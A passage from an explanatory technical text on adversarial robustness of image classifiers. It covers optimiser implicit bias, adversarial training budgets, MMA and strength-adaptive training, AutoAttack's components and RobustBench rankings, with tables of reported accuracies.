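| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

Coordinate descent is best against ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 and sign gradient descent against ℓ1. Readers may expect sign gradient descent to be best against ℓ∞ attacks, because it and the strongest ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier both move every entry by the same amount. The term "ℓ∞ margin" adds to the confusion. *Watch Your Step* (2026) describes sign gradient descent as maximising this margin, but there ℓ∞ measures the weights, and the corresponding attack is ℓ1.

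Most deep networks are trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam reaches the ℓ2 solution if the constant stays fixed, and the solution for ℓ1 attacks if the constant is zero. The result for a zero constant also depends on how many examples Adam uses per step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam without the constant moves to the ℓ2 solution when it processes one example at a time. Neither solution is the one for ℓ∞ attacks, which most image benchmarks use.

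One can also choose the solution explicitly by adding a penalty λ‖w‖ to the ordinary loss. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier for that norm. This is because a small penalty allows large weights, and with weights of norm B, the exponential loss on the nearest point is about e^(−B × margin). When B is large, that point accounts for nearly all the loss, so the best way to reduce the loss is to increase its margin. In this limit, an ℓ1 penalty gives maximal robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ∞ penalty against ℓ1 attacks.

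The way the classifier is written also affects which weights gradient descent favours. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) replace each weight with a difference of two squares, u² − v², and run gradient descent on u and v. The new form can express the same classifiers, but gradient descent now favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm, as coordinate descent does. They do not prove that it reaches the smallest such norm. Faghri and colleagues find a similar change in linear networks with one convolutional layer and a final linear layer, for which gradient descent gives maximal robustness against perturbations with a limit on every frequency component.

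### Adversarial training at a smaller budget

These results also show that training below the maximal ε does not always waste robustness. In the three-point example, gradient descent eventually moves the boundary to 1 at every training budget below 2, including zero. It does so at ε = 1 even though all boundaries between 0 and 2 are equally good under the objective.

Li and colleagues prove that the same is true in any number of dimensions when the attack is ℓ2. Adversarial training with gradient descent reaches the maximum ℓ2 margin at any smaller budget. For ℓ∞ attacks it doesn't. Tsilivis and colleagues show that adversarial training then minimises a mixture of two norms,

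‖w‖ in the optimiser's norm + λ × ‖w‖ in the dual of the attack norm

where λ grows with ε. With gradient descent and ℓ∞ attacks, the mixture is ℓ2 plus λ times ℓ1. The result moves towards the maximally robust classifier only as ε approaches its maximum, and at the maximum every optimiser in the family arrives at the same solutions. Coordinate descent has no such conflict, since both terms are ℓ1.

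Faghri and colleagues describe implicit robustness as free because it adds no attack to each training step, but it can take a very large number of steps. Li and colleagues cite a bound on the distance between ordinary gradient descent's solution and the maximum-margin direction. The bound shrinks like 1/log T after T steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from ten thousand to a hundred million. Adversarial training can improve the rate to roughly 1/√T, but the proof sets ε just below its maximal value, which the developer would have to know. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) likewise finds that gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, while adversarial training needs only polynomially many.

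### The synthetic experiments

Faghri and colleagues tested their results on random data. Each input had 100 entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a random linear rule assigned the labels, so the classes were always linearly separable. They varied the number of training points from 100 down to about 3, trained each classifier for 10,000 steps, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They measured robustness by attacking the training points at a range of budgets and recording the largest budget at which no attack succeeded.

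For each attack norm, one optimiser and one penalty reached the maximal ε, and they were the ones that the theory predicts. The advantage over the others grew as the number of training points fell, which makes sense because fewer points leave more freedom in the choice of weights. (The 2021 text credits coordinate descent with the ℓ2 result in one place. Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, corrects this to gradient descent.)

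They then compared adversarial training with an explicit penalty against ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier only when they gave it the maximal ε. Without that value, a developer would have to train classifiers at many budgets and compare them. The penalty reached the same robustness once λ was small enough. This is a practical advantage because the developer knows which way to adjust λ, whereas the right ε could be larger or smaller than the current guess.

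Coordinate descent ended slightly below the exact solution from convex-optimisation software because 10,000 steps weren't enough, and numerical errors kept λ larger than the theory requires. For a linear classifier, there is little need to search for ε. Tsilivis and colleagues first ran coordinate descent on clean data to find the maximal ℓ∞ budget, then chose their training budgets as fractions of it.

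### Robustness away from the training points

The maximal ε describes the training set and can depend on very few points. Adding a negative point at 2.9 to the three-point example reduces the maximal ε from 2 to 0.05, because the boundary now has to fit between 2.9 and 3. If the new point is mislabeled, a single labeling error has caused this drop. Faghri and colleagues defend the strict requirement on security grounds, since a single wrong prediction is a vulnerability, but acknowledge that it only ensures perfect accuracy near the training points.

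Tsilivis and colleagues studied robust accuracy on new inputs under ℓ∞ attacks. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic data, using either gradient descent or coordinate descent. When the labels depended on all 512 entries of the input, the two methods generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the robust generalisation gap was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. Coordinate descent also did better when the labels depended on only about four entries, but it lost its advantage when they depended on many entries and each input had only a few nonzero entries. The best norm for the weights therefore depends on the data as well as on the attack.

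A very small penalty may also lead to worse performance on new inputs. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) used ℓ∞ attacks to train linear classifiers on 1,000 noiseless examples with 8,000 entries each. Classifiers with a substantial ℓ2 penalty had lower clean and robust test error than the maximum-margin solution that training approaches as the penalty vanishes. Stopping gradient descent early had a similar effect, so robust overfitting doesn't require mislabeled or noisy data.

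Their analysis of linear regression, where the output is a number instead of a label, suggests why. The learned weights have one part that points in the true direction and another that is error. An attacker who may not change the true answer can exploit only the error. A penalty shrinks both parts, but at first it reduces the error faster than it damages the useful part. This shows that fitting the attacked training set perfectly, with the widest possible margin, can be a poor way to get robust accuracy on test data. It doesn't directly test the classifier that Faghri and colleagues recommend for ℓ∞ attacks, which minimises the ℓ1 norm.

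### Data that no linear classifier fits

If the training data aren't separable, no classifier satisfies the definition even at ε = 0. Faghri and colleagues consider relaxing it by maximising ε while keeping the average worst-case loss below an allowance ξ, which they call slack. They don't pursue this version, because ξ is another arbitrary constant and brings back the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

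For the original three points, with the logistic loss and any positive ξ below about 0.46, the largest ε is still 2. At ξ = 0.58 it rises to about 2.2, but the boundary moves to 0.74 and the true radius around the training points falls to 1.74. Once ξ reaches 0.64, the classifier that labels everything positive qualifies at every budget, so there is no largest ε. The developer must now choose ξ instead of ε, and the effect of ξ on robustness is harder to foresee.

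Deep networks can usually fit their training sets, so separability is less of an obstacle. The difficulty is removing δ from the problem, because a network's score doesn't split into a clean part and an attack part as a linear score does. Faghri and colleagues show that a similar formula, with the size of the score's gradient in place of the size of the weights, works if the network behaves linearly near every training point. The formula fails if the score curves within the budget. For example, a network can have almost no gradient at a training point while its score changes sharply nearby.

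The theory of optimisers is also weaker for many nonlinear networks. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes that steepest descent on these networks generally reaches only a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the optimiser still affects robust accuracy. On MNIST images of 2s and 7s at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, sign gradient descent gave networks with one hidden layer a robust test accuracy 4.11 points higher than gradient descent did, although both fitted the attacked training set perfectly. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better.

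## Deep networks trained without one preset budget

Deep networks have no formula like the one that gives a linear classifier's maximal ε, so a developer who wants the most robust network at some budget has to train several and compare them. Faghri and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a wide network and found that the most robust network at a given test budget was the one trained at that budget.

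Faghri and colleagues also tried TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. For a linear classifier, shrinking the penalty on the weights led to the largest margin, but shrinking the TRADES penalty made the network less robust, even at the best training ε. They hypothesize that a large enough network and enough training would reverse this.

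### Training at one budget and testing at another

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, report a finer comparison. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network at eight fixed ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each result at eight budgets. Here is part of their grid, with ε in units of 1/255 and accuracies in per cent:

| Training ε | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
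| 4 | 90.4 | 66.3 | 33.5 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 77.9 | 63.9 | 48.2 | 32.1 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 61.1 | 51.7 | 43.1 | 33.7 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| 24 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The best training budget here is somewhat above the test budget. Training at 12 gives the highest accuracy at 8, and training at 8 gives the highest accuracy at 4. The differences are only a point or two, so training at the test budget is still a decent rule, and it preserves more clean accuracy. Raising the training budget from 8 to 12 gains 1.8 points at a test budget of 8 but loses 7.3 points on clean images.

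At a training budget of 24, the network fails to learn. At 28 and 32, it scores exactly 10% at every test budget, which is what a classifier would score by giving every image the same label. Linear classifiers ended up the same way when ε was too large.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found a starker mismatch on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A network trained at ε = 0.1 classified 73.0% of test images correctly at 0.1, but only 8.4% at 0.2. Durgule concludes that robustness is highly specific to the budget. The results support this only for attacks larger than the training budget, because the network trained at 0.2 scored 68.2% at 0.2 and 75.3% at 0.1, beating the network trained at 0.1 on that smaller budget. Its clean accuracy was just 1.6 points lower. This was one small network, and Durgule attacked it only with PGD, but Ding and colleagues'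 grid has the same asymmetry. Training at too small a budget leaves a network exposed to larger attacks, while too large a budget mostly reduces clean accuracy, with a steep drop on CIFAR-10.

### A separate margin for every image

A fixed ε treats all training images alike, although some are much easier to defend than others. In the example of model A, the ten inputs had distances to the nearest error ranging from 0 to 14. Ding and colleagues call this distance the margin of an input, and they propose to enlarge the margins directly. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, aims to

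minimise over θ: Σ max(0, d_max − dᵢ) + β Σ Lⱼ

The first sum runs over the images that the network classifies correctly, where dᵢ is the margin of image i. The second runs over the misclassified images, which have no margin to enlarge, and Lⱼ is their ordinary loss. The constant β balances the two sums. The cap d_max is the margin that the method treats as large enough. With a cap of 12, model A's input at distance 2 would add 10 to the first sum, the input at distance 9 would add 3, and the inputs at 12 and 14 would add nothing.

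MMA training has a different goal from the maximal ε. A maximally robust classifier has the largest possible minimum margin, whereas MMA training maximizes the sum of the margins, counting each only up to the cap. One image that cannot be classified robustly therefore has little effect, but the method gives no guarantee for any particular image.

An input's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it to the decision boundary. Enlarging the margin is awkward because this perturbation has to be found by a search, and the result changes with the network's weights. Let L be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that the network is right when L is negative and the boundary is where L = 0. Ding and colleagues prove that training can enlarge the margin by finding the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, then changing the weights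 to lower L at that point.

Suppose L rises by 0.1 for each 1/255 of perturbation and reaches zero at 6/255. If a weight update lowers L at 6/255 by 0.2 and the slope stays about the same, L reaches zero at 8/255 instead. For smooth functions, the gradient of the margin is exactly a multiple of the gradient of L at the point where L reaches zero. For networks with kinks, Ding and colleagues show only that some change of the weights both lowers L at that point and enlarges the margin.

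Finding the shortest successful perturbation exactly is out of reach for a deep network. The practical method approximates it for each small batch of images:

1. Separate the images that the network gets right from those that it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with ten steps of PGD, using the margin found for that image in the previous pass as the budget.
3. If the attack succeeds, shorten the perturbation along the same direction until it only just reaches the boundary. If it fails, lengthen it, up to slightly more than d_max.
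4. Store the resulting length for the next pass, and leave out the perturbed image if the length is d_max or more.
5. Update the weights using the ordinary loss on the misclassified images, plus one third of the loss on the correctly classified clean images and two thirds of the loss on their perturbed versions.

### What a fixed budget does to a margin

The same analysis explains what ordinary adversarial training does to an image whose margin differs from ε. The image above has a margin of 6/255. If the network is trained at ε = 4/255, the highest loss within this budget is L = −0.2. A training step that lowers this loss moves the point where L reaches −0.2 farther from the image. The boundary lies beyond that point, so the step raises a lower bound on the margin.

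At ε = 8/255, the worst loss is +0.2, and a training step pushes the place where L reaches +0.2 further out. But the boundary is now closer to the image than that place, so the step raises only an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself may shrink from 6/255 to 5/255. A successful step is certain not to shrink the margin only when ε equals the margin. The theorem covers one image at a time and uses L as the loss, whereas real training uses a different loss and averages over many images, so the theorem is better read as an explanation than as a guarantee.

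It does lead to a testable prediction. Margins are tiny at the start of training, so a large ε exceeds nearly all of them, and starting with a small ε and increasing it should help. Ding and colleagues tested this by raising ε evenly from 0 to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data. The network had failed to train at a constant 24/255, but with this schedule it reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

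Training on MNIST failed at a constant budget of 0.45, but gradually raising the budget to 0.45 was enough to make it work, giving 98.9% clean accuracy and 87.3% robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.4. MMA training with a cap of 0.45 scored 85.2% at the same test budget.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2 attacks. By the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in a network trained at a fixed ε of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA training with a cap of 3. They conclude that fixed-budget training fails on hard images. The comparison favors MMA training, because 2.5 was the largest ℓ2 budget they tried and that network had a clean test accuracy of only 65.2%. Many of the images with tiny margins were probably misclassified. A network trained at a fixed ε of 1 had 83.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy at 1, close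 to the MMA network's 82.1% and 46.4%. The MMA network did better at a test budget of 2, with 17.9% robust accuracy against 11.9%.

### MMA training against fixed budgets

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, an image counted as robust only if it survived 320 attacks. Ten were PGD runs against the network itself, and the other 310 were perturbations that Ding and colleagues had built against the 31 other networks in the study. The table again gives ε in units of 1/255 and accuracies in per cent:

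| Network | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed ε = 12 | 77.9 | 63.9 | 48.2 | 32.1 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, cap 20 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

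The best evidence for the method is that the MMA network with a cap of 32 has almost the same robust accuracies as the network trained at a fixed 12, while its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Compared with the network trained at 8, the MMA network is more accurate at the larger budgets and less accurate at 4. The two are about equal at 8, where a second MMA network with a different random seed scored 46.0%.

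Another way to avoid choosing a single ε is to train networks at several budgets and combine their predictions by vote. Such an ensemble had a clean accuracy of 87.4%, 3 points above the MMA network, but it was slightly less robust at every budget and has to run several networks for each prediction.

TRADES trains at a fixed ε, yet it is more accurate than the MMA network on clean images and at every budget up to 12, and falls behind only from 16 onwards. Its average over clean accuracy and all eight robust accuracies is the highest in the CIFAR-10 comparison, at 30.5% against 29.4% for the MMA network. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it in their own set-up, so some of the difference may come from the network rather than the method. Still, training at a fixed ε can evidently also give good accuracy over a range of budgets.

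The MMA scores may also be too high. At a budget of 16, the MMA network with a cap of 32 correctly classified 30.0% of images under direct PGD. Adding perturbations built against other networks lowered this to 18.9%, but changed the score of the network trained at a fixed 8 by less than 0.1 points. An attacker with the network's weights should do at least as well as one without them, so direct PGD was clearly missing harmful perturbations, and the transferred ones may have missed some too.

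Ding and colleagues knew about this problem. Without the clean-image term in step 5, the loss was so flat around each image that PGD struggled to find the boundary during training. Adding the term reduced the gap but didn't close it. They also checked 100 test images with an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, though that is a small sample for a method whose gap is widest at large budgets. The attack succeeded on none of the images where PGD had failed.

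### Fixing the loss instead of the size

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* that perturbations of a fixed size do less harm to a network as it becomes more robust during training. They argue that this weakening of the attack causes robust overfitting, so they fix how much harm the attack must do and let the perturbation size vary.

Their setting ρ is a target for the loss on each attacked image. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so at ρ = 1.5 the attack aims to lower that probability to about 22%. The budget starts at zero. If the clean image already has a loss of at least ρ, it goes into training unchanged. Otherwise the budget grows by 2/255 and PGD takes up to three steps. This repeats until the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a maximum, ε_max. A maximum is needed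 because some images never reach the target, even at 255/255.

With ρ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large ρ it is adversarial training at ε_max. In between, a higher ρ brings robust accuracy closer to clean accuracy. The two are nearly equal at ρ = 2.2, and training fails above that. The likely reason is that a network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. If the attack always raises the loss to nearly that level, learning can barely lower it below 2.3.

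Yu and colleagues treat a small difference between clean and robust accuracy as a goal in its own right. It is a poor goal by itself, because a classifier that labels every input "cat" has a difference of zero.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack as well as PGD, which makes their results more informative than most on this subject. They also separated its two effects. One version only weakens the attack, stopping early on images that reach ρ before 8/255. The other strengthens it, letting the budget grow past 8/255 on images that haven't reached ρ. All robust accuracies below are in per cent at a test budget of 8/255. The first three columns describe the best checkpoint and the last one the end of training:

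| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8 | 82.0 | 52.6 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| Weakened, ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 8 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Strengthened, ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 14 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| Strengthened, ρ = 1.5, ε_max = 20 | 71.9 | 56.1 | 46.0 | 44.9 |
| Strengthened, ρ = 1.7, ε_max = 14 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Strengthened, ρ = 2.0, ε_max = 14 | 74.6 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 46.3 |

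Weakening the training attack slightly raises both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD, but it lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points. PGD may therefore also overstate the robustness of MMA training, which likewise trains on the mildest perturbation that succeeds and which Ding and colleagues tested mainly with PGD. Yu and colleagues list several other methods that end the attack as soon as the network makes a mistake, and the same doubt applies to any that rely on PGD scores.

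With a stronger attack, adaptive training just matches fixed-budget training under AutoAttack. The best of the 19 reported settings gains 0.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 5.6 points of clean accuracy. The comparison includes only one fixed budget, ε = 8, so fixed-budget training was not tuned in the same way. In Ding and colleagues' grid, raising the fixed training budget from 8 to 12 also increased robust accuracy at 8 slightly and reduced clean accuracy a lot, so the gain may not come from adapting the budget.

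The effect on robust overfitting is larger. At the end of training, AutoAttack accuracy is 47.2%, compared with 42.9% for fixed-budget training. But stopping fixed-budget training at its best checkpoint gives 48.2%, with much better clean accuracy.

### Whether the choice of ε has gone

MMA training comes closer to removing the choice, because its cap can be far too high without doing much harm. Training works well with a cap of 32/255, while fixed-budget training failed at 24/255. Nearly all images fall short of the 32/255 cap, since the network classifies less than 1% of them correctly under attacks of that size. Ding and colleagues also choose the final checkpoint by the average margin on held-out images, which avoids the second choice of ε that early stopping usually requires. However, a developer still has to decide which cap gives the better network, because raising it from 12/255 to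 32/255 lowers clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4% and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.4% to 47.2%.

Strength-adaptive training replaces the fixed perturbation budget ε with two settings, a target loss ρ and a maximum perturbation size ε_max. A target loss adapts better than a fixed budget when the network changes. Yu and colleagues report that a budget of 40/255 made training fail for a small network but not for a wider one, whereas with ρ = 1.5 and a generous ε_max, accuracy fell at a similar rate in four networks of different widths as the attack grew. But ρ is no easier to choose on principle than ε. It resembles the loss allowance ξ that Faghri and colleagues considered and dropped for linear classifiers, except that ρ is a minimum loss for each attacked image and ξ is a maximum for the average loss.

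Yu and colleagues compared their settings by robust accuracy at 8/255, so their tuning still depended on a chosen test budget. The best settings also depended on the training method. When they combined their approach with AWP, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights, the best ε_max they found was 9/255 instead of 14/255. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 2 points.

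## RobustBench: a public ranking at fixed budgets

Ding and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47.2% at 8/255 for their MMA network with a cap of 32/255. On RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, the same network scores 41.44% at the same budget but under different attacks. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 so that every network would face the same attacks at the same budget.

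### Why authors' own attacks were not enough

Researchers who proposed a new defence used to choose the attacks that tested it. They set the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss, and a poor choice of any one made their defence look better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observe that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defences incorrectly. They blame the lack of a test that works without retuning for each defence, and propose AutoAttack, which needs no tuning.

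AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 recently published networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Errors of this size change which defence looks best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at exactly 8/255, the highest reported robust accuracy was 68.7%. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, which ranked that network 17th. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network fell from a reported 58% to 53.42% and ranked fourth.

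### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein trace many of the failures to two features of ordinary PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255, which can cross the whole permitted range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

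The other feature is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The correct label then has a probability of about 84%. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the network's answer for any image, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary precision calculates a gradient of exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the network is no more robust than before.

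Croce and Hein therefore add a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ are the three highest scores and z_y is the score of the correct class, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −( z_y − highest score of any wrong class ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

For the scores 4, 2 and 1 it equals −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67, and it has the same value for 400, 200 and 100. It is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

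AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one particular wrong class. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes there are.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It also makes nine runs.
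4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the resulting scores, and may query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

The attacks differ this much because each of them fails badly on some networks. Here are the robust accuracies, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured for three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network, with each attack run separately:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
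|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, early-stopped | 57.0 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

The second network has a clean accuracy of 81.3%, so the cross-entropy attack barely lowered its accuracy. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, PGD with the same loss worked much better.

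AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. It lowered the k-winners-take-all network's reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but the figure dropped to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. Square Attack uses only the network's scores, yet it had beaten attacks that use the network's weights, which was a sign that robustness was overstated. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

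The limit of 100 steps may also be too low. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran Auto-PGD and FAB for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and found that they often reached their best values after AutoAttack would have stopped. This probably affects robust accuracy less than the loss, because raising the loss on an image that the network already misclassifies doesn't lower the accuracy further.

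### What the ranking admits and reports

RobustBench has four rankings for adversarial attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted the defended networks in each and averaged their scores:

| Data set | Norm and budget | Defended networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
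| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. The ℓ∞ ranking allows a much larger change of 8/255 per value, which helps explain why scores are higher in the ℓ2 ranking. Separate rankings cover common corruptions, which are image changes that can occur without an attacker. Their scores are averaged over types and severities of corruption instead of being based on the worst case.

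A network can enter only if AutoAttack has a fair chance against it. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds:

- Networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks get nowhere with them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- Networks that use randomness when classifying. Their answer to the same image can vary from run to run, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
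- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Calculating gradients through that process is very expensive or impractical.

Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack, which an expert designs for the particular defence. RobustBench says that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised. Excluding these designs makes the scores more trustworthy, but the ranking then leaves out any defence whose robustness really does depend on randomness or optimisation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that they will lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist.

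Entrants must also publish a paper describing their method and provide the trained weights, so that the organisers can run the evaluation themselves. An entry without weights may appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

The ranking orders networks by "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has achieved. For each network, it also lists the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable, whether training used extra data, the architecture and the place of publication. Seven of the CIFAR-10 entries, including TRADES, carry a note that they use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

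### The leading entries

In April 2026, these entries led the two ℓ∞ rankings for small photographs:

| Data set and place | Entry | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2nd | MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3rd | A smaller network from the first paper | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
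| CIFAR-10, 6th | MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 2nd | MeanSparse (2024) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 3rd | MixedNUTS (2024) | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |

MeanSparse has the highest CIFAR-10 score in the AutoAttack column, 75.28%, and Bunzel calls it the most robust network, but an adapted attack lowers its score to 73.10%. MeanSparse is an operation that its developers add to a network after training, in this case the network that ranked first at the time. To calculate gradients, the adapted attack replaces operations that block them with smooth approximations. This removes the apparent gain of 1.6 points and leaves MeanSparse 0.6 points below the original network.

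The same thing happened twice more. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, MeanSparse appears to add 2.1 points to the leading network, but ends up 0.4 points below it under the adapted attack. A second MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-10 falls from 72.08% to 68.94% under the same kind of attack, below the original network's 71.07%. A change can therefore still raise a network's score on a fixed test by making the test less effective, and it takes an adapted attack to detect this.

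Sorting by robust accuracy also makes it easy to overlook networks with slightly lower robust accuracy but much higher clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, is less than a point below the CIFAR-100 leader in robust accuracy but almost 8 points above it in clean accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the leader is the better choice only when more than about 90% of images are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 27%.

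*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives ImageNet scores for two networks near the top of the ranking. On 1,000 images, Swin-L had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%, and ConvNeXt-L had 78.8% and 60.1%. Sampling error alone is about 1.5 points with that many images, so the difference between the two networks could be due to chance. In the ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, the leader in late 2020 had a clean accuracy of 94.74% and a robust accuracy of 80.53%.

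Progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has slowed. Robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method to 65.87% for the leader in late 2020, and has gained fewer than 8 points since. No entry in the April 2026 ranking dates from after 2024. Researchers may have stopped beating the leader, or they may have stopped submitting.

### The case for one fixed budget

Reporting at a single budget was already the most common practice when RobustBench began. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020:

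| Budgets at which the paper reports robust accuracy | Papers |
|---|---|
| One | 12 |
| A few | 5 |
| A wide range | 5 |

Three of the five papers with a wide range of budgets study randomised smoothing, a method that averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image. It yields a certified distance for each image, so reporting many budgets takes almost no extra work. A fourth paper derives an error bound with ε as a variable. Only one of the 22 papers reports attacks on ordinary, non-random networks over a full range of budgets.

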